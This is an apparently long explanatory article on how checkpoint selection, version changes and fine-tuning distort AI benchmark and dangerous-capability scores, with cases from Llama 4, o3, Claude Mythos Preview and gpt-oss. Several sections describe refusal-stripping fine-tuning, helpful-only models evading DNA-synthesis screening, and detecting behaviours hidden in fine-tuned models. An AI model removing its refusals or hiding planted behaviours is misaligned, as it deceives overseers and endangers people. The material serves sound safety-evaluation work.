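Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail the same tasks, which reduces the bias. Each checkpoint's error has a part it shares with the others and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all five scores together, so it doesn't affect which is highest, and it averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the expected inflation. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.7 between checkpoints, the shared part accounts for 70% of the variance and the separate part for 30%. The separate part then has a standard deviation of 5 × √0.3, or about 2.7 points, and the expected inflation falls to 5 × √0.3 × 1.163, or about 3.2 points.

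The multiplier grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, as these figures for the same 100-task test show:

| Equally able checkpoints | Expected inflation, independent errors | Expected inflation, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 5.1 points |

Xu and colleagues prove the general form of this result for leaderboards. When entries are tied, the top score is inflated by approximately δ/√N, where N is the number of tasks and δ is the expected largest error, scaled to a single task and adjusted for correlation. In the independent example, a single task has a standard deviation of 50 points, so δ is 50 × 1.163, or about 58. Dividing that by √100 gives 5.8 points, as before.

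For a given amount of noise and correlation, choosing the best result inflates the score most when the checkpoints are equally able. If one checkpoint is much better than the rest, it will usually score highest because of its ability, and its score will be inflated very little. To calculate a correction, a reader therefore needs to know the number of checkpoints, how far apart their scores are, and how strongly their errors are correlated, which the results on individual tasks would show.

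### Thresholds and repeated looks

Safety teams often compare each checkpoint's score with a threshold, and every comparison is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose that the threshold is 60% on the same 100-task test and the checkpoints' true score is 50%. The threshold is then two standard errors above the true score, and a single checkpoint has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding it by luck. The chance that at least one of five does so, if their errors are independent, is

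1 − (1 − 0.023)⁵ ≈ 11%

If the scores of five checkpoints have a correlation of 0.7, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold by luck is about 7%. With 20 independent checkpoints, it would be about 37%. A developer could keep the chance at 2.3% for five independent checkpoints by requiring a score of about 63% instead of 60%. But a higher threshold would make it easier to miss a checkpoint that had truly reached 60%, so in safety testing it makes more sense to keep the original threshold and use new tasks to retest any checkpoint that exceeds it.

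A highest score just above the threshold is much weaker evidence than one well above it. If the threshold were 54%, each of the five checkpoints would have about a 21% chance of scoring above it, even though none has a true score above 50%. At least one of five independent scores would exceed the threshold about 70% of the time. A highest score of 55% would then be about what luck and selection would produce. It would justify more testing, and a cautious developer might add safeguards in the meantime, but it would not show that any checkpoint's true score was above the threshold.

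Reporting the highest score strengthens a rule-out claim, because the highest of several scores is less likely to fall below the threshold than the score of one checkpoint chosen in advance. This is the statistical case for Anthropic's highest-score rule. The strength of the claim also depends on how far the highest score is below the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a checkpoint with a true score of exactly 60% would score below it about half the time, and the other four checkpoints would add little protection if they were much weaker. If the highest of the five scores is 50%, the conclusion is safer, because a checkpoint with a true score of 60% would score that low less than 3% of the time.

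The SWE-bench correction subtracts the expected inflation to give a better estimate of the selected checkpoint's true score, which is what a customer wants to know. A safety team making a rule-out claim needs to know how high the true score could plausibly be, so it should not rely on this correction alone. It should either leave the maximum uncorrected or calculate an upper confidence limit that accounts for all the checkpoints tested.

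Neither the highest-score rule nor the bootstrap can correct for under-elicitation. Suppose the five checkpoints would each succeed on 65% of the tasks in a good harness, but the evaluators' harness lowers each score by 15 points. The measured scores will then vary around 50%, and the highest will typically be about 56%, below a threshold of 60% that all five could exceed. Resampling the tasks would not help, because each resample contains the same failures. Even if the highest score is just above the threshold, the checkpoints' actual ability may be well above it. Evaluators have to improve the harness, budget or prompts and run the test again.

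### Choosing on some tasks and reporting on others

The simplest way to avoid an inflated score is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its score on another. Luck on the first set then doesn't affect the checkpoint's expected score on the second. However, splitting the tasks makes both the choice of checkpoint and the reported score noisier. If 100 tasks are split in half, the standard error of a 50% score rises from about five percentage points to seven.

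Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate version called SIREN for developers who search automatically for good prompts or program settings. They distinguish the winning prompt's score from the performance to expect if someone ran the whole search again and used its result on new tasks. When a search reuses the same questions many times, the winning score can be much higher than that expected performance. In SIREN, the evaluator waits until the search has ended, then freezes a shortlist of candidates and tests them on questions the search never used. The evaluator splits these questions at random into two parts, uses scores on one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and reports scores from the other. The evaluator repeats this with different splits (ten in the main experiments) and averages the results.

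The weights come from a formula called softmax, in which a candidate with score *s* receives a weight proportional to exp(*s*/τ). A low τ gives nearly all the weight to the best candidate, and a high τ spreads it more evenly. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and measured scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. Two candidates with scores of 0.30 and 0.35 would get about 49% and 51%. At this setting SIREN's result is close to the average of the shortlist, so a developer who intends to release only the best candidate can't use it to estimate that candidate's score.

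The SIREN experiments used mathematics and law questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro and 11 openly available models. In mathematics, after a random search for prompts, reporting the highest score gave results 3.06 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN's results were within about 0.01 points of it. Part of the 3.06 points is the real difference between the best candidate and a near-average of the shortlist, because the reference value was itself calculated with softmax weights. In the same mathematics tests, reporting the highest score correctly showed whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases, against 42 for SIREN. In law, with prompts from an optimisation tool called DSPy, both methods were right in 40 of 44 cases.

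In SIREN, each question can affect the result directly, when its score goes into the report, or indirectly, by changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues calculate both effects for every question, then build confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the questions many times to see how much the result varies. They prove that these intervals become accurate as the number of questions grows, provided that the search is over, the shortlist is fixed and the weights change smoothly with the scores. This guarantee doesn't cover the variation that would come from running the search again and getting a different shortlist. It also doesn't automatically cover a rule that always picks the single best candidate, because a tiny change in scores can change which candidate is picked. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, intervals for that rule contained the true value only 89.8% of the time,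 compared with at least 93.7% for the softmax version.

A developer could apply the same procedure to a fixed shortlist of checkpoints, but most developers release only one. They can answer the question more directly with the usual method of choosing a checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting its results on another.

Selection does not always inflate a score noticeably. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained small add-ons that make a fine-tuned model describe behaviour hidden in it, such as switching to French when it sees a particular marker. The score was the share of 100 prompts on which at least one of five answers described the behaviour correctly. They chose from up to eight checkpoints in each of seven settings. To check whether this inflated the scores, they randomly split the prompts in half 200 times, selecting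 a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The held-out scores were within 0.003 of the published ones.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the 200 splits reuse the same 100 prompts. If one checkpoint wins in most splits, its average over the held-out halves will inevitably be close to its score on the full set. New prompts would have been a stricter test. The task, which was to describe hidden behaviour, also differs from the capability tests in a system card. Still, the result is consistent with the two-model simulation, in which a clear leader's score was hardly inflated.

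### Variation between tasks, runs and checkpoints

The remedy for a noisy score depends on where the noise comes from. A single run's score depends on both which tasks the benchmark contains and random variation in the model's answers, and the usual standard error does not separate the two. Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of five points whichever source is responsible. The model may solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never. Rerunning the test would then give the same score, and only a different set of tasks could change it. Or the model may have an even chance of solving each task. The score would then vary by about five points from run to run, and using new tasks of equal difficulty would add no further variation.

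Repeated runs reduce only the inflation caused by variation between runs. Ettinger and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on GPQA, which gives a rough idea of the size of that variation. If five equally able checkpoints each had one run with that much variation, it alone would inflate the highest score by about 1.7 points (1.5 × 1.163). Averaging three runs of each checkpoint before choosing would reduce the inflation to about 1.0 point. Anthropic's 25 runs of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified all used the same 500 tasks, so they did not reduce the luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues resampled tasks but kept each entry's published answers, so their leaderboard correction of 0.90 points includes no separate allowance for variation between runs.

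Checkpoint variation remains even with unlimited tasks and runs, because training keeps changing the model and performance does not improve smoothly. This variation can be hard to separate from other noise, as in Kutsyk and Zieliński's French-switching case. They trained an add-on for each of five checkpoints of the fine-tuned model. The share of prompts with a correct description was at most 0.08 for the first two checkpoints, rose above 0.50 at the third, and dropped slightly at the last. They attribute the drop to randomness in the answers and in the model that graded them. The jump at the third checkpoint is far too large for that explanation, but only repeated runs could show whether the drop reflected a real change in the model.

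The number of attempts could also change the apparent difference between checkpoints. For a model that slipped poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, one add-on checkpoint scored 0.91 and another 0.81 with a single answer to each prompt. With five answers allowed, as in the published results, their scores were within about 0.01 of each other. A developer who picked the better checkpoint from single answers would have seen an advantage that mostly disappeared in the published measure.

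The appropriate remedy also depends on the decision that the score has to support:

| Problem | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen checkpoint happened to suit the tasks | Score it on held-out tasks | Error from the limited number of held-out tasks |
| The chosen checkpoint had a lucky run | Average several new runs | Luck in the choice of tasks |
| Scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints | Average the scores of several neighbours | Any error that the checkpoints share |
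| Readers cannot tell how strong the selection was | Publish every checkpoint's score | Under-elicitation, which affects all the scores |

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints is useful for judging whether a training method works, because the result does not depend on stopping at a lucky moment. The average is less useful to a customer. If the developer releases a checkpoint that is truly two points better than its neighbours, the average understates the product's performance. The developer should instead report that checkpoint's score from new runs on held-out tasks.

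For a rule-out claim, an average can hide a checkpoint that scores above the threshold. If four checkpoints score 40% and a fifth scores 65%, the average is 45%, which is below a threshold of 60%. The full set of scores lets readers see the exception and ask whether a repeat test confirmed it. Publishing the results for each task as well would let outsiders measure how correlated the checkpoints' errors are and repeat the calculation that Xu and colleagues made for the leaderboard. The developer could do this without running more tests, and for hazardous subjects it could publish passes and failures without the questions.

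## Llama 4, o3 and Claude Mythos Preview: different versions under one name

Publishing every checkpoint's score helps readers only if they know which checkpoints they can use. On April 5, 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and let anyone download the weights. In the announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta promoted Maverick partly with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417. Meta attributed that score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download that day.

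Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. On the scale Arena uses,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

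Within days the operators criticised Meta, writing in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025) that it should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025). The operators then ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd. The rank doesn't show how many points separated the two versions, and scores on this leaderboard are close together, but the 1417 was not the score of the model Meta had released.

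The German news site Heise reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Meta defended itself by saying it experimented with all sorts of versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise added that the Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". The label was accurate, but a reader could easily take an experimental chat version to be the released model with minor adjustments. In its sentence about the score, Meta did not warn that the downloadable version might do worse.

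Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. If he is right, Meta's published results had the same fault as a table that takes the best figure in each column from a different checkpoint. He didn't say which results came from which model, so outsiders can confirm only the Arena case.

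### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Meta had tried many other versions before the release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 models that Meta was testing under private names on the main leaderboard, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Developers could see each version's score and did not have to publish it. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models. They first contacted the operators after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than models with private weights.

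Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their count shows that Meta had many versions to choose from, but not how much that choice raised its score, or even whether the experimental Maverick scored highest.

To estimate the possible gain from testing several versions, Singh and colleagues entered two pairs of Cohere's models. The first pair were identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily account for the 17-point difference. The second pair were different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance alone. Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer who tests many versions with an average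 score of 1200. Their reported gains conflict, with about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and about 100 points from only 10 versions in the section's summary.

Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how widely the versions' scores are assumed to vary, and that the researchers had chosen this figure arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes produces a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also rejected the charge of favouritism, arguing that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of the year.

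Separating luck from real differences between versions resolves most of the disagreement about the size of the gain. After *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes. The best of 27 equally good versions would typically score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and about 13 points too high after 3,000. Arena's 11 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of luck, but luck alone could hardly produce a gain of 50 or 100 points. A gain that large requires versions that voters like to different degrees, as Singh and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

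New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on the score. If the operators added 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000, about a third of the inflation would remain, or 7 of the 22 points. The real difference in popularity would also remain. Arena regards this as a benefit, since testing helps developers find their best model. This defence is fair when the developer releases the version it chose and voters' preferences match what customers need. In the Llama 4 case, Meta released a different version, so more votes for the experimental version could not have made its score apply to the product.

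Willison also thought Arena's first response missed the point. Arena had said that it published only the score of the model a developer released, but a developer could still test dozens of versions and hide the scores of all the others. The public could have used those scores to judge how reliably the company builds good models.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its first reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, any score based on votes from before a model's release counted as preliminary until enough new votes arrived, however many versions the developer had tested. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also required developers who wanted a public score before releasing a model to confirm in writing that the tested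 model was identical to the one they intended to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one.

Under the new rule, Arena would have had clear grounds to remove the experimental Maverick. But developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw some, which lets them choose which score to publish. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

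### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize tested it both times on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed and has to work out the rule. All the scores below are for the 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish:

| Version | Setting | Score |
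|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | High effort | 60.8% |
| Released o3-pro | High effort | 59.3% |

The preview results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at six samples and about 57 million at 1,024 samples. The cost in dollars is less certain because ARC Prize estimated it from the prices of other OpenAI models, first o1-pro and later o3-pro, and its figures changed when it switched. ARC Prize's table currently lists $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the next version of the test, lists $200 and $20,000.

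OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. That is a legitimate use of a training set, and the scored puzzles were different, but practice on similar puzzles may still have helped. ARC Prize wrote that it could not tell how much this training contributed to the score because it had not tested a version without it.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public, it confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists four other differences. The released model could take images as well as text, and it had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, but had fine-tuned it for chat and other product uses. ARC Prize also added a notice to the top of its December post so that readers would know the old scores did not describe the released model.

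The score differences within each version come from compute. The o3 preview's weights were the same in both runs, so apart from chance variation, the extra 11.8 points came from allowing about 170 times as many tokens. The released o3 similarly scored almost 20 points higher at high effort than at low effort.

The gap between the versions is harder to split into separate causes. The smallest such gap in the table, between the preview at six samples and the released o3 at high effort, is about 15 points. With 100 puzzles this is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Compute may explain part of it. A later ARC Prize table lists the preview at about $26 per puzzle at its cheaper setting, calculated at o3-pro's prices, and o3-pro itself at $4.16. If both figures reflect the same price per token, the preview used roughly six times as many tokens.

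But there is also some evidence that the weights mattered. OpenAI sells o3-pro as a version of o3 that works longer on each problem, and it cost about eight times as much per puzzle as o3 at high effort without scoring any better. For extra computing alone to explain the gap, it would have had to help the preview much more than it helped the released model. This is only a hint, because o3-pro may use its extra computing differently from a system that draws six or 1,024 samples. A proper test would run both sets of weights with the same number of samples and the same token limit. Separating the effect of the puzzle training from that of the product fine-tuning would also require a preview trained without the puzzles.

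ARC Prize's first test of the released o3 at high effort shows how incomplete results can mislead. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which would have put it between the preview's two scores. ARC Prize refused to rank this result because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. It later published a score of 60.8%. At medium effort, only seven answers were missing and ARC Prize counted them as wrong, so the true score could be as high as 60% instead of 53%.

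### The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The public versions of Llama 4 and o3 scored lower than the versions in their announcements, whereas the later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps.

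AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this checkpoint had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new model release, because later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates.

Doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% sounds like a large improvement, but ten attempts are too few to establish it. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check such small numbers. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, the nine successes would be divided at random between two groups of ten, and one group would get exactly three of them with a probability of

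C(10, 3) × C(10, 6) / C(20, 9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 15%

Adding the more uneven splits, in which that group gets two, one or no successes, raises the chance to 18.5%. Either group could have had fewer successes, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is twice that, or about 37%. By the usual standard, this chance would have to be below 5% for the split to count as evidence of a difference. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

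The result is also only weak evidence that the checkpoints are equally good, because a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 12 points worse to 60 points better.

No earlier model had completed "Cooling Tower", including, according to The Decoder, the earlier Mythos version. If that version also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for the difference between zero and three completions, which is also inconclusive. But both results favour the newer version, and together they make a real improvement more likely than either does alone. Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt would be more sensitive than counting only complete attacks, because it would distinguish an attempt that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 5.

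Even a reliable difference in success rates might come from the test conditions. The token budget appears to have been the same, since AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both rounds, but AISI does not say whether it used the same harness. A better harness could make the same checkpoint complete more attacks, so AISI would have to rerun the old checkpoint in the new harness, or confirm that the test conditions had not changed, before attributing the difference to further training.

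A reader of the April results could have concluded that Mythos Preview was unable to complete the "Cooling Tower" attack. The newer checkpoint, under the same name, was the first to complete it, and did so three times. Whether the difference came from training, the harness or luck, the earlier failures were not a safe basis for ruling out that Mythos Preview in general could complete the attack.

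### Carrying a result from one version to another

Outside testers often have to work on an unfinished model. Developers also run slow or expensive tests on unfinished models, as Anthropic did with its virology trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and its AI research tests for Claude Opus 5. Counting only tests of the final weights would exclude much of this work, or force developers to leave a finished model unused for weeks while testers repeated the tests.

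If the tested and released versions have identical weights and settings, the test results apply to the release without further argument. A developer that publishes the weights can also publish a checksum of the version it tested, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Anyone can then check the download against it. If customers can only use the model through the developer's servers, outsiders must rely on the developer's word, as Arena does, or on an auditor. The settings need checking too, because even with unchanged weights, customers would not have got the preview's 87.5% from o3 without 1,024 samples per puzzle.

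If the weights have changed, the developer should say what kind of training came between the two versions. ARC Prize's five differences are a useful starting list because each affects some results more than others. Fine-tuning for chat could greatly change a score based on visitors' votes. Safety training could make results on refusals out of date while barely changing what the model knows. Further reinforcement learning on programming or security problems is the most worrying change for a rule-out claim about cyberattacks, because it is meant to improve the model at closely related work.

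A description of the training only gives a reason to expect similar results. To check, the developer can decide how large a difference it would tolerate, then give both versions the same inexpensive test with the same harness and budget. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within the tolerated range. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because the interval can still be wide, as it was for the two Mythos checkpoints.

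Suppose the limit is five percentage points, and the two versions get the same total score but disagree on 10% of the tasks. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10/*n*) for *n* tasks. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval is about 6 points either way, which exceeds the limit. With 500 tasks, it is less than 3 points either way, so the developer can reasonably treat the versions as equivalent on tasks of that kind.

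The inexpensive test must also be hard enough to reveal a change. Mythos Preview completes six of AISI's long cybersecurity tasks, which are separate from the two simulated attacks, every time. Two checkpoints that score 100% on these tasks could still differ widely on "Cooling Tower". Anthropic used automated scores to justify running its virology trial on an earlier checkpoint, but those scores have the same weakness because the tests for the more serious biological threshold were largely saturated. Having a few experts repeat part of the trial with the final model would have been a better check.

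If an early checkpoint completes a dangerous task, a cautious developer should assume that the final model can do it too, unless there is good evidence that later training removed the ability and that fine-tuning could not easily restore it. An early checkpoint's failure supports ruling out the ability in the final model only if later training is unlikely to have helped. For a product claim, however, the developer needs to confirm an early success on the version that customers will get.

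A developer with little time before a release can therefore begin with the dangerous tasks that the earlier checkpoint failed. If the new version's true success rate on such a task is 30%, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. If the rate is 3%, the chance is 26%, so ten more failures would rule out a large jump in ability but not a small one.

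## gpt-oss and reasoning models: how fine-tuning changes the score

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, so the version the developer tested may not be the one people use. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests miss what a determined attacker could do by training the model to stop refusing or to get better at harmful work. Before the release, these OpenAI researchers did this kind of training themselves and tested the results.

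This was unusual. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared the dangerous-capability tests of seven developers. It credited only Anthropic and OpenAI with testing helpful-only models and listed no developer as having fine-tuned a model for the dangerous tasks themselves.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They worked with the larger model, using further reinforcement learning to produce a helpful-only version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They also trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity.

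| Field | Versions of gpt-oss-120b | Closed model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Original, helpful-only, biology-trained | o3, helpful-only | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Cybersecurity | Original, helpful-only, cybersecurity-trained | o3, as sold to customers | None |

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with o3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold called High. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. If that judgement was right, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below High too.

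Fine-tuning on biology raised gpt-oss's score on a set of long questions about creating biological threats from zero to above the human experts' score of about 20%. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The model remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

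The biology-trained version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first on the tacit-knowledge test. The study used a near-final checkpoint and the model card used the release version, which may explain the difference. The one-point lead is weak evidence that the biology-trained version has more tacit knowledge than o3, since it disappeared between two nearly identical checkpoints.

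Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The main test was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The cybersecurity-trained version did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained version was three points below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Access to a browser hardly helped either, and the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most failures were general problems, such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

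Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by retrying. They fitted this curve to the results on professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. The curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts. An attacker might manage that many when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system. The estimate depends on the shape of the curve, which always approaches 100%. If the model could never solve 30% of the challenges, no number of attempts would get it to 75%.

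### Limits of the study and the reviewers' objections

The biology-trained gpt-oss was generally more capable than the other open-weight models. But Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much the release added to what attackers could already do. Without browsing, the original gpt-oss scored about the same as another open-weight model on most of the tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

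That conclusion depended on when the models were compared. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that each release in a series could seem harmless compared with the last, even as capability rises to a dangerous level, so developers also need to consider a model's absolute capability.

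The study may have underestimated what a skilled attacker could achieve. The training data was fairly small and lacked, among other things, examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and the harnesses were simple. The researchers also did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out or cut back before pretraining. They have some evidence that this omission mattered little. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut back in the same way, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests after the same training against refusals. But these are different models, so the comparison only indirectly measures the effect of the missing data.

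OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked highly urgent. OpenAI added a protocol test that was not available online, reported refusals separately from other failures, and plotted how scores changed with the number of attempts.

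OpenAI declined the other three urgent recommendations. One was to use a harness that picks the best of several attempts in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part of the work and expected little further gain. Another was to drop a protocol test called ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. The third was to count closed models' refusals as zero when comparing them with open ones. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so it would learn little about real malicious tasks from doing this.

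The harness recommendation matters most for claims that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds, because a better harness could raise them. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss did not reach High with the methods available to a leading developer in mid-2025, which few attackers could have matched. It is weaker evidence about later years, because attackers can apply new methods to the public weights.

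### What a helpful-only score measures

The original gpt-oss's score of zero on the threat questions measured its willingness to answer, not its knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* contains a similar pair of results for a closed model, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. SecureBio tested OpenAI's representative launch candidate and a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint, which it calls "railfree". One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening used by DNA manufacturers. The launch candidate refused, while the helpful-only version set a new record, finding a known but inconvenient method on a large majority of attempts.

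OpenAI had switched off its content filters for these tests, so the refusal came from the model. The launch candidate scored higher on three of four biology knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had previously tested. METR (2026) also received both the final checkpoint and a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A helpful-only version can differ from the released model in more than its refusals. A developer may make it from an earlier checkpoint, so it lacks the effects of later training. For Olmo 3, the training after preference tuning raised mathematics scores and lowered factual recall. A helpful-only version made from the preference-tuned checkpoint could therefore score lower than the released model on mathematics and higher on factual recall, even with no refusals on either test.

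To detect a difference of this kind, the developer has to test both versions on tasks that neither refuses, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPQA, because a task that one version refuses can't reveal it. If the helpful-only version does worse on those shared tasks, its scores on dangerous tasks probably understate what the release version could do if it didn't refuse. For a rule-out claim, the developer should use the higher of the two versions' scores on each task, as Anthropic does across checkpoints in its automated biology tests.

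Evaluators who can test only a version of a model that refuses some questions have to decide how to count the refusals, and the choice can reverse a ranking. On a test of rare biological knowledge, SecureBio gave GPT-5.4 a score of 57.2% on the questions it answered, but the model had refused about 16% of them. Counting those as failures would lower its score to about 48%. A pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%, so GPT-5.4 ranks higher only if refusals are left out. Neither method measures GPT-5.4's full ability, because leaving refusals out is misleading if the refused questions were harder or easier than the rest, and counting them as failures assumes that the model would have got them all wrong.

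Some refusals also contain answers. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of the DNA-screening samples, but it typically still submitted something partly correct. In one protein-design task, it stated a refusal in every run but scored above zero because it offered an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. Excluding runs with a refusal would have left SecureBio with no result for this task, and scoring every refusal as zero would have hidden the help the model gave.

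### Base models and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning can also make the ranking of two models depend on how many attempts each gets, even when neither refuses anything. Reasoning models have improved most through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, before and after RLVR.

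Suppose that a base model has a 0.05 chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of them with probability 0.8 and never solves the other 40. If attempts are independent, the expected scores are

base model: 1 − 0.95^k

tuned model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.2^k)

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
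| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

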